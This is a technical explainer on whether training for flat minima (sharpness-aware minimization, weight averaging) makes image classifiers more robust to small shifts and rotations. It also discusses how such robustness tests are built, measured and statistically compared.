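# Whether training for flat minima makes image classifiers more robust to shifts and rotations

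## What flat minima are and how training finds them

A neural network that classifies images contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the network makes few errors on a set of labelled pictures. Many different settings of the weights do about equally well on those pictures. Researchers call a setting a flat minimum if changing all the weights a little barely raises the training error, and a sharp minimum if a tiny change raises it a lot. Since the 1990s, some researchers have argued that networks at flat minima do better on pictures they were not trained on, and several training methods are now designed to find such minima. Some also hope that a network that tolerates small changes in its weights will tolerate small changes in the picture, such as a slight rotation or a shift of a few pixels.

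Rotating a correctly labelled photograph by up to 30 degrees may well change the label a network gives it, even though a person would still recognise the subject. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested such rotations on ResNet-50, a standard image network, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network labelled 76% of the unaltered test photographs correctly and 68% after a random rotation. When the experimenters tried 31 angles on each photograph and gave credit only if the label was right at every angle, the figure fell to 45%.

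DINOv2, a much newer model than that network, has the same weakness. In one example from *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved a crop window a few pixels across a photograph of a golf ball, and the probability DINOv2 assigned to "golf ball" changed drastically. For about 7% of their test photographs, at least one single-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label.

### Loss, curvature and sharpness

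Training adjusts a network's weights, written together as $w$, to reduce a number called the loss, $L(w)$. The loss is lower when the network gives higher probability to the right labels on the training pictures. The gradient, $\nabla L(w)$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, computes the gradient on a small random batch of pictures, changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch, and repeats with a new batch. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of each change.

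At a minimum the gradient is zero, so it cannot tell a flat minimum from a sharp one. For that one needs curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. The Hessian, $H$, is the square table of second derivatives of the loss: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes. Near a minimum $w^*$, a small move $\delta$ changes the loss to roughly

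$$L(w^* + \delta) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

Each eigenvector of $H$ is a direction in which the loss rises like a parabola, and the matching eigenvalue measures how steep that parabola is. A network has millions of eigenvalues, so people summarize them with a single number. One choice is the top eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, which describes the worst direction. A move of length $\rho$ raises the loss by at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$. Another is the Hessian trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues (and also of the diagonal entries of $H$) and describes a random direction. Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$ on average. "Sharpness" can refer to any such number. These measures can rank two networks differently, so it matters which one a study used.

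All of these quantities come from the training pictures, but people care about accuracy on other pictures. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new pictures collected from the same source and in the same way as the training set. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on pictures that differ in kind, such as drawings when the training set had photographs, or rotated photographs. Any such difference between training and test data is called distribution shift. The classic experiments on flat minima, described below, measured in-distribution accuracy, so applying their conclusion to rotated pictures is an extrapolation.

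### Sharpness-aware minimization and weight averaging

The best-known method that aims at flatness is sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. In place of the loss at $w$, SAM tries to reduce the highest loss anywhere in a small ball around $w$:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(w + \epsilon).$$

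For given weights, the inner part looks for the perturbation $\epsilon$, no longer than $\rho$, that does the most damage. The outer part then chooses weights for which even that damage is small. If one adds and subtracts $L(w)$, the objective splits into the ordinary training loss plus a sharpness term, the amount by which the loss can rise within distance $\rho$. (Foret and colleagues also add a standard penalty on large weights.)

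Finding the worst perturbation exactly at every step would cost far too much. The method therefore treats the loss near $w$ as a plain slope, and on a plain slope the worst perturbation is a step of length $\rho$ straight uphill. One update goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of pictures and compute the gradient $g = \nabla L(w)$.
2. Climb to a nearby point of higher loss, $w + \hat\epsilon$, with $\hat\epsilon = \rho\, g / \|g\|$.
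3. Compute a second gradient there, on the same batch.
4. Go back to $w$ and step downhill using the second gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w + \hat\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Each SAM update needs two gradients where SGD needs one, so a step takes about twice as much computation. The only new setting is $\rho$, for which Foret and colleagues found 0.05 a solid default. Since $\hat\epsilon$ depends on $w$, the exact derivative contains an extra term involving the Hessian, which they dropped for speed. In an early experiment, restoring the term made the results worse. That is a bit odd if SAM works simply by minimising the objective above, and is an early hint that another mechanism may be involved.

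Stochastic weight averaging, or SWA, gets to flat regions with no sharpness term at all. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, start from a network that has been through all or most of its normal training. They continue SGD with a learning rate that stays high, or that drops and jumps back up in cycles, so that the weights keep wandering instead of settling. After each pass through the training set, or at the low point of each cycle, they fold the current weights into a running average,

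$$w_{\mathrm{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\, w_{\mathrm{SWA}} + w}{n + 1},$$

where $n$ counts the settings already in the average. The average never feeds back into training. Many networks contain batch normalisation, layers that rescale internal signals using their mean and spread over the training data, and nobody has collected those statistics for the averaged weights. One last pass over the training data supplies them.

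Izmailov and colleagues found that stochastic weight averaging (SWA) reaches flatter solutions than SGD alone. Late in training, they observed, SGD circles the edge of a broad region of low loss, and the average of points on the edge lies inside the region. They tested this with a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, by moving the weights away from each solution in ten random directions. They had to move the weights much further from the SWA solution to raise the error by a given amount. The SWA solution had slightly higher training loss than the SGD solution but lower test error.

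That gain may have a cause other than flatness. Averaging along an optimiser's path goes back to Ruppert and Polyak around 1990, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) suggests that it reduces noise and might substitute for lowering the learning rate. If so, the flatter solution could be a by-product. Later methods build on both ideas. SWAD averages more densely than SWA and stops before overfitting, while curvature penalties add a quantity such as the Hessian trace directly to the training loss.

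### How the claim grew

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber presented the idea of flat minima at a conference in 1994, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and developed it further in *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that a network at a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, because its weights can be rounded to a few digits without spoiling the fit, while weights at a sharp minimum need many digits. The minimum description length principle holds that shorter descriptions of the data tend to hold up better on new data, so flat minima should overfit less.

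They also built an algorithm that searches for weights that have low error and can be changed within a large box around them without harm. In their first test, the networks had to tell whether a point in the plane lay to the right of zero, with enough noise in the data that no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained with the algorithm on 200 points came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit. Ten ordinary networks with the same starting weights were 1.1 to 1.4 points above it. But the algorithm had also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the flat networks were in effect much smaller, and it is hard to say how much of the gain came from flatness itself.

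In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to modern networks to study why those trained with large batches did worse on test data than those trained with small ones, even when both fitted the training data equally well. Large batches are useful because they make training easier to spread over many processors. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks, each five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches holding a tenth of the training set. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around the solution, divided by one plus the loss at the solution, and multiplied by 100.

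| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% / 77.3% | 28.6 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% / 46.5% | 29.9 / 259 |
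| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% / 57.8% | 12.8 / 422 |

In every row the large batch gave a sharper and less accurate network. Their explanation was that a gradient from a small batch is a rough estimate, and its noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not out of wide ones.

Sharper minima consistently went with lower accuracy, but a larger rise in sharpness did not always mean a larger drop in accuracy. On handwritten digits, sharpness rose by a factor of more than 150 and accuracy fell by a fifth of a percentage point, while on the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by three points. Comparing sharpness across networks is unreliable, though, because each has its own loss surface. Keskar and colleagues also tried to improve large-batch training with several methods, including data augmentation. Accuracy partly recovered, but the minima stayed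 relatively sharp.

Batch size affects more than sharpness. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) points to a remark in the same study that small batches left the weights farther from where they started. A larger batch also means fewer updates per pass through the data. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes work in which the accuracy gap came from the small number of updates and disappeared once the experimenters adjusted that number. If that is right, the sharpness in the table may accompany poor accuracy without causing it.

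SAM was the next big step because it deliberately sought flat minima and improved accuracy. Foret and colleagues used it to cut a wide residual network's error from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks without SAM for twice as many passes to make up for SAM's extra computation. All runs used randomly cropped and mirrored training pictures, so SAM's gains came on top of some augmentation. But the test pictures were the standard ones, upright and unaltered.

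### The rescaling objection

By then, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) had found a mathematical problem with sharpness. They showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can change a network's sharpness enormously without changing its output for any input.

The smallest example has two weights. Let

$$f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x),$$

where relu, the most common building block of its kind in image networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Train it on a single example, $x = 1$ with target $y = 1$, and let the loss be half the squared error. For positive $w_1$ that gives

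$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2 .$$

Any positive pair with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ fits perfectly, so the minima form a long curve. Taking second derivatives at a point on the curve gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{tr}\,H = w_1^2 + w_2^2 .$$

The trace is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$. At both points, the eigenvalue for the direction along the curve is zero, so the top eigenvalue equals the trace. SAM's measure of sharpness, the increase in loss under the worst perturbation of length 0.05, is about 0.0026 at the first point and 0.125 at the second.

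The two settings compute the same function. For positive $x$ both return $x$, and for negative $x$ both return zero. The two networks are therefore equally robust to any change in the input, even though one is fifty times sharper. The same rescaling works in real relu networks. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged, because relu lets the two factors cancel. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled to make its top eigenvalue arbitrarily large. The 1997 definition, which measures flatness by volume, cannot rank the minima of such a network either, because it counts all of them as infinitely flat.

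SAM does respond to this difference, even though it doesn't affect the function. Suppose the first weight sits at 10 while the second bounces between 0.11 and 0.09, on either side of the curve. Over one bounce each way, ordinary gradients push the first weight down with a net force of 0.002, while SAM's gradients, with $\rho = 0.05$, push it down with a net force of 0.072. The weights drift along the curve towards $(1, 1)$, which lowers the trace but leaves the function essentially unchanged, so this flattening doesn't improve robustness.

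This shows that a good network can be sharp, but not that ordinary training ends up at places like $(10, 0.1)$. Dinh and colleagues accept the observation that, among minima which training actually finds, the better ones tend to be flatter. In the two-weight example, rescaling also cannot push the trace below 2, so very flat networks might still be reliably good. Normalisation weakens the case for this. When a layer divides out the size of its own weights, multiplying them by any positive number does not change the output, and Dinh and colleagues show that every minimum then has versions with the same outputs that are arbitrarily sharp and arbitrarily flat. They prove this for weight normalisation and expect much the same of batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use.

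### Scale-adjusted sharpness

The usual reply is to measure each perturbation relative to the size of the weight. A change of 0.05 is small for a weight of 10 but large for a weight of 0.1, so each weight should be changed by a percentage of itself. Kwon and colleagues proposed a measure of this type, adaptive sharpness, in 2021. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves that rescaling the weights doesn't change this measure if the network still computes the same function, because the allowed perturbations scale with the weights.

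In the example, the average-case version replaces the trace by $H_{11}w_1^2 + H_{22}w_2^2$. This equals $1 + 1 = 2$ at $(1,1)$ and $0.01 \times 100 + 100 \times 0.01 = 2$ at $(10, 0.1)$. Likewise, raising both weights by 5% changes their product from 1 to 1.1025 at either point.

This fixes the specific fault that Dinh and colleagues exploited, but two gaps remain. First, adaptive sharpness still depends on the overall scale of a classifier's outputs. Multiplying the final layer by ten makes the network more confident without changing how it ranks the labels, so adaptive sharpness changes even though accuracy on any set of pictures, rotated or not, stays the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore adjust the outputs to a standard spread before measuring sharpness. Second, weights can be rewritten in more complicated ways than multiplication. Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *A Reparametrization-Invariant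 Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry* (2022), argue that scale-adjusted measures therefore solve only part of the problem. Their own measure tracks how much the network's predicted probabilities change, regardless of how far the weights move.

### Finding flat models and making models flat

Suppose someone trains fifty networks, measures a scale-adjusted sharpness for each, and finds that the flatter ones do better on rotated images. The networks will also differ in learning rate, augmentation, length of training and other settings, any of which could produce both the flatness and the robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and accuracy on new data are closely correlated across models, from a weak one, that the least sharp models do well regardless of how the others do. Even if the strong hypothesis is true, it makes a causal link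 possible but doesn't prove one.

One way to test the effect of SAM is to train the same network twice, once with SGD and once with SAM, and compare the two on rotated pictures. Any reliable difference is an effect of SAM, which is useful to know when choosing a training method, but it may not be an effect of flatness. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks and proved that flatness guarantees good results on new data in some settings. In other settings, some of the flattest networks do badly on new data and sharpness-minimising algorithms fail. In a third kind of setting, some of the flattest networks do badly but the algorithms still do well. Flatness alone cannot explain that success, since the bad networks are just as flat.

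Rescaling a network's weights can change its plain sharpness without changing its output on any image. So if flattening helps with rotated images, it must also change the function the network computes. A convincing experiment would show robustness rising as scale-adjusted sharpness falls, and would compare the flattened network with one that reached the same accuracy on upright images by another method.

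## How tests with small crops and rotations are built and read

To test a trained network with small crops and rotations, the experimenter slightly shifts, crops or rotates each labelled test picture, keeps its label, and counts how often the network still classifies it correctly. Seemingly minor details, such as the colour used to fill the corners left empty by rotation, can change the score by more than ten percentage points.

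### Altering the pictures

The experimenter starts by choosing how far the pictures may move. Besides rotating pictures by up to 30 degrees, Engstrom and colleagues moved them by up to roughly a tenth of their width. That meant 3 pixels for the small pictures of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs. Rotating by an angle $\theta$ about the centre and then translating by $(\delta u, \delta v)$ sends the pixel at $(u, v)$ to

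$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v .$$

Without a shift, rotating a picture by an angle $\theta$ about its centre moves a pixel at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. The table gives this movement for a pixel in the middle of an edge, where $r$ is half the picture's width. It also gives the share of a square picture that the rotation leaves blank, which is $1 - 2/(1 + \sin\theta + \cos\theta)$. The same share of the original picture is cut off.

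| Rotation | Movement, 32-pixel picture | Movement, 224-pixel picture | Share left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.4 pixels | 9.8 pixels | 4% |
| 15° | 4.2 pixels | 29.2 pixels | 10% |
| 30° | 8.3 pixels | 58.0 pixels | 15% |

Image changes described as "small" vary widely in size. A 30-degree rotation moves the edge of a CIFAR-10 picture more than twice as far as the largest translation Engstrom and colleagues allowed. If a network classifies their translated images more accurately than their rotated ones, this may be because the rotations are bigger changes.

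Experimenters often fill the blank areas left by a shift or rotation with black or with a mirror image of the nearby pixels. Shifman and Weiss avoid blanks by starting from a larger picture. They resize each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 window, and move the window, so that real scenery enters on one side as it leaves on the other, as it would if a camera turned slightly. Other experimenters use cyclic translation, in which the column of pixels that leaves on the right comes back on the left. This keeps every pixel but creates a picture that no camera would produce.

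Rotating an image requires resampling, because most pixels of the new picture correspond to points between pixels of the old one. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels, which blurs fine detail. For example, moving a picture by half a pixel both across and down turns a single white pixel on black into four pixels at a quarter of the brightness. Shifts by whole pixels need no resampling.

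The experimenter must also check that the label still holds. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, state this assumption formally: for every alteration $t$ in the chosen set, the altered picture $t(x)$ has the same label as $x$. It holds for the insects in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues, 2025), since an insect rotated by 90 degrees is still the same insect. It can fail for digits. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the test counts the answer "9" as an error even though a person would consider it correct.

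Rotating a digit by up to 30 degrees rarely makes it unreadable or turns it into a different digit. One network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on altered digits correctly labelled 97.9% of the MNIST test digits under every rotation and translation they tried, so at most about 2% can have changed in this way. Tests with much larger angles need a separate check.

### Average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and agreement

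Suppose there are $N$ test pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $K$ alterations $t$. Write $f(x)$ for the label the network gives to $x$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy is the chance of a correct label under a random alteration:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i)) = y_i].$$

Worst-case accuracy gives credit for a picture only if the label is right under all $K$ alterations:

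$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{t}\, \mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i)) = y_i].$$

Agreement leaves the correct label out of it and compares the network with itself:

$$G = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i)) = f(x_i)].$$

Two networks tested at ten angles can have the same average accuracy, 90%, but very different worst-case accuracy. If a network fails on the same tenth of the pictures at every angle, its worst-case accuracy is also 90%. If it fails on every picture at exactly one angle, its worst-case accuracy is zero. A network that labels every picture "dog" scores 100% on agreement, however low its accuracy.

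Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, show how agreement relates to accuracy by comparing the network's label for each picture before and after the alteration. Let $h$ be the share of pictures that go from right to wrong, $r$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $w$ the share that go from one wrong label to another. Accuracy falls by $h - r$, while the share of changed labels is $h + r + w$. A rather unstable network can therefore lose little accuracy. For example, if $h$ is 10%, $r$ is 4% and $w$ is 5%, accuracy falls by only 6 percentage points although 19% of the labels have changed.

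### Random and worst-case alterations

The ImageNet rotation results quoted earlier come from a larger experiment, in which Engstrom and colleagues compared average and worst-case accuracy on three image datasets. Their networks were standard convolutional designs from around 2016, so the numbers don't reflect the current state of the art. For the worst case, they combined the 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical translations, giving 775 combinations per image.

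| Accuracy of standard networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Translation, random / worst | 98.6% / 89.8% | 88.5% / 66.2% | 73.2% / 60.4% |
| Rotation, random / worst | 95.7% / 71.0% | 75.4% / 24.7% | 67.9% / 45.0% |
| Both, random / worst | 94.2% / 26.0% | 60.9% / 2.8% | 63.4% / 31.4% |

Random alterations barely affect the digit network, but worst-case alterations make it fail on almost three quarters of the digits. The average score is more relevant when a camera happens to be tilted, and the worst-case score when an opponent can choose the tilt.

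Worst-case accuracy also depends on the number of alterations tried. The ImageNet network was right 63.4% of the time under one random alteration, 47.8% when it had to be right under all ten random alterations, and 31.4% when it had to be right over the full grid. A worst-case score is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the grid. Adding more alterations eventually makes little difference. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), a finer grid of 7,500 alterations lowered accuracy only slightly compared with a coarser one.

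If the network's mistakes were independent across alterations, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time ($0.634^{10}$). It got all ten right 47.8% of the time, so its mistakes are heavily concentrated on certain pictures, which it gets wrong at many angles, while it never gets others wrong.

Following the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the translation is a poor way to find the worst alteration. When Engstrom and colleagues tried it with 200 steps per picture, accuracy on ImageNet was 63.1%, about the same as for a single random alteration. The loss rises and falls so often as the angle changes that the search gets stuck. A study that relied on this method would badly overstate robustness.

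### Moving a picture by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six convolutional networks from the Keras and PyTorch software libraries, each on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made a single one-pixel change to each photograph, without searching for a harmful alteration, and recorded whether the network's top label changed.

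They made that change in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it somewhere on a black canvas of 224 by 224, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the canvas with averages of nearby pixels in place of black.
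- They left the small photograph where it was on the black canvas and enlarged it by one pixel.

With the cropped squares, the three PyTorch networks changed their label for 6% to 7% of the photographs. On the black canvas they changed it for 18% to 20%, and the Keras version of ResNet-50 reached 29%. People could not see a difference between the two pictures in any of the four set-ups.

Much of the 30% rate comes from the unusual pictures. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged the photograph on the canvas to about the size the networks expected, the rate fell to about 10%. They also scored how typical each test photograph was by how closely it resembled its nearest neighbours in the training set. With ordinary crops, the rate of label changes was almost zero for the most typical photographs and close to 30% for the least typical. A one-pixel test thus partly measures how familiar the test pictures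 are, and two studies with different pictures can get very different rates from the same network.

Azulay and Weiss trace the failure to the way these networks discard detail. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so if the picture moves, the layer's output moves with it. But many layers keep only every second position of their output, and after several such layers the remaining positions form a coarse grid over the picture. In one of the six networks the grid points lie 60 pixels apart, and exact invariance is guaranteed for only one in $60^2 = 3{,}600$ translations. The network has to learn invariance to the other translations from its training pictures, and Azulay and Weiss argue that it does so mainly for pictures similar to those it was trained on.

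### Borders, blur and missing objects

A fall in accuracy may come from the black corners, the blur or the loss of part of the object beyond the picture's edge, none of which has much to do with position or angle. Engstrom and colleagues checked the effect of missing content by training and testing networks on pictures with a wide black border, so that nothing could leave the view. On CIFAR-10, a random alteration lowered accuracy by 21.6 points with the border and 31.7 without it, so lost content may account for about a third of the original fall. On ImageNet, the fall was larger with the border (27.0 points) than without it (12.6), so missing content can't be the main problem there.

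The filling strongly affects accuracy. In another of their experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained on altered pictures with black filling had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% on test pictures with black filling and 40.6% on those with mirrored filling. A network trained with mirrored filling scored 54.0% when tested with mirrored filling and 41.5% with black. Scores from studies with different fillings are therefore not comparable. Even within one study, a method looks better than it should if it is the only one trained with the filling used in the test.

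Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, remove the black borders by tiling copies of the picture into a mosaic, moving the mosaic and cutting out the central patch. For a plain translation, this is equivalent to cyclic translation, and cyclic tests can overstate robustness. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a network guaranteed by design to give the same output under any cyclic translation. They moved a window inside a larger photograph, so that real scenery entered at the edge, and used only photographs in which the object stayed fully visible in every crop. At least one single-pixel translation still changed AFC's label for 2.7% of the photographs, and the figure rose to 12.3% for nine-pixel translations. Their method seems better than tiling when the larger photograph is available.

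Blur is harder to remove, because every rotation except a multiple of 90 degrees needs resampling. A simple control would be to blur the upright pictures by a similar amount and measure how much the blur alone lowers accuracy. Right-angle rotations avoid the blur and, on square pictures, the blank corners, but they can't test robustness to small rotations.

### Newer models

In 2024, Shifman and Weiss measured agreement for several more recent models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the table, "random" is the chance that the label stays the same after a random translation, and "all" is the share of photographs whose label stays the same under every translation tried.

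| Model | Clean accuracy | 1 pixel, random / all | 9 pixels, random / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% / 86.5% | 91.6% / 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% / 94.4% | 96.3% / 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% / 93.5% | 95.9% / 84.2% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 99.1% / 97.3% | 96.6% / 87.7% |

The newer ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 are much steadier than ResNet-50, but nine-pixel shifts still change DINOv2's label for about one photograph in six. Of the four models, AFC has the lowest clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered pictures) but the highest agreement, so a model with higher clean accuracy is not necessarily steadier.

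Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) found similar results on other tasks. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, they rotated pictures of letters and compared the internal features that CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, three widely used image models, computed before and after. The features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and became less similar beyond that, most of all in DINOv2. They also showed chatbots two pictures and asked whether the second could be a rotation of the first. With photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.0% of the true pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 85.3%. With sketches, the figures fell to 84.8% and 73.2%. Newer models have since replaced both chatbots.

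*What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 could label each region of a photograph. Its overlap with the correct regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.762 for unaltered pictures and 0.760 after a cyclic translation, but 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation. DINOv2 therefore still depends on a picture's orientation. None of these 2026 experiments measured classification accuracy over small rotations, so comparing them with the older figures can't show how much progress has been made.

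### Higher accuracy without lower sensitivity

Many studies report that a new training method improves accuracy on altered pictures and conclude that it makes the network more robust to the alteration. Often the numbers don't support this. Take two invented networks:

| | Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 94.0% | 85.0% | 9.0 points |
| Network B | 95.5% | 86.5% | 9.0 points |

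Rotating the pictures lowers both networks' accuracy by 9.0 points, so they are equally sensitive to rotation. B is 1.5 points more accurate than the other network on rotated pictures, the same lead it has on unaltered ones. That lead is a real advantage for anyone who has to label rotated pictures, but it doesn't show that B is more robust to rotation. This mistake is especially easy to make with flat-minimum methods, because the best known of them were designed to raise accuracy on unaltered pictures.

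Ratios offer another way to compare the losses. A keeps 90.4% of its clean accuracy and B keeps 90.6%, which is about equal. But A's error rate rises from 6.0% to 15.0%, a factor of 2.5, while B's rises from 4.5% to 13.5%, a factor of 3, so B is the more sensitive network by this measure. Since the conclusion can depend on the measure, the experimenter should choose it before seeing the results. A better solution is to compare networks with the same clean accuracy, or to look only at pictures that both networks label correctly before the alteration.

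The size of the loss is misleading on its own as well. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to its pixels. Random rotations and translations cost it 21.9 points, against 31.7 for the standard network, which looks like an improvement. Yet its accuracy on the altered pictures was lower, at 58.3% against 60.9%. The loss had shrunk because clean accuracy had dropped to 80.2%. (A network that guesses loses nothing at all.)

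Reporting accuracy on both clean and altered pictures lets a reader catch either mistake. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a method that trains a network to rely on the same parts of a picture before and after a flip or rotation. On ImageNet, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.30 points. Higher clean accuracy therefore can't explain the gains, but they are small enough that one has to ask whether they are due to chance.

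### How large a difference has to be

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ pictures, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.35 percentage points at 86% on 10,000 pictures. If someone tested A and B on separate sets of 10,000 pictures, the difference between their altered accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.49 points, and the gap of 1.5 points would be about three standard errors.

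Normally both networks are tested on the same pictures, which allows a more precise comparison. Only the pictures that one network gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose that, of 10,000 altered pictures, 400 are classified correctly only by B and 250 only by A. The difference is 150 pictures, or 1.5 points, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{400 + 250} \approx 25$ pictures, or 0.25 points. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses this principle. It requires both networks' results for each picture, but many papers publish only the totals.

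If each of 10,000 pictures is tested at ten angles, the standard error should be computed with the picture as the unit, not each of the 100,000 results. Mistakes cluster on certain pictures, so the ten results for one picture largely repeat each other. The difference between two networks' losses in accuracy also needs its own standard error, because it combines four accuracies.

All of this concerns two trained networks. A claim about a training method must also allow for chance, because each training run starts from different random weights and uses the images in a different order. The variation can be large for this kind of test. Azulay and Weiss found that shifting a crop by one pixel changed the predicted label 6% of the time for the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 and 14% of the time for the Keras version. The two versions share a design, but their training recipes may have differed too,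 so chance may not explain the whole gap.

Suppose accuracy on altered pictures varies between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one run per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.7 points from this variation alone, so a gap of 1.5 points is only about twice the standard error. With five runs per method, the standard error falls to 0.3 points. More test pictures would not reduce this error, because they only measure the accuracy of the networks already trained more precisely.

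## Why flatness in the weights might protect against a changed image

The main reason to expect flat minima to help with shifted or rotated images is that a network's first layer multiplies pixels by weights, so a change in the pixels can have exactly the same effect as a change in the weights. A network that tolerates the weight change then also tolerates the matching change in the image.

### A changed picture as a change in the weights

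Write the picture as a list of pixel values $x$ and the first layer's weights as a table $W$, so that the layer computes $Wx$. If the picture changes by $d$, the layer computes $W(x+d) = Wx + Wd$. To get the same numbers from the original picture, one can add to the weights

$$D = \frac{W d\, x^\top}{|x|^2}.$$

Since $x^\top x = |x|^2$, this gives $Dx = Wd$ and therefore $(W + D)x = W(x+d)$. Other weight changes also satisfy this equation, but this one is the smallest. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is $|Wd|/|x|$.

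A single unit with weights $(2, 1)$ outputs 10 for a two-pixel picture $x = (3, 4)$. Raising the first pixel by 0.5 raises the output to 11. Changing the weights to $(2.12, 1.16)$ instead has the same effect. That weight change has size 0.2, which equals $|Wd|/|x| = 1/5$, where $W$ is the original weights and $d$ is the change to the picture.

Later layers receive only the first layer's output, so the network's answer is the same either way. If the loss on this picture stays low under every weight change of size up to $\rho$, it also stays low under every picture change with $|Wd| \le \rho|x|$. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to connect SAM, which perturbs the weights, with adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to raise its loss as much as possible.

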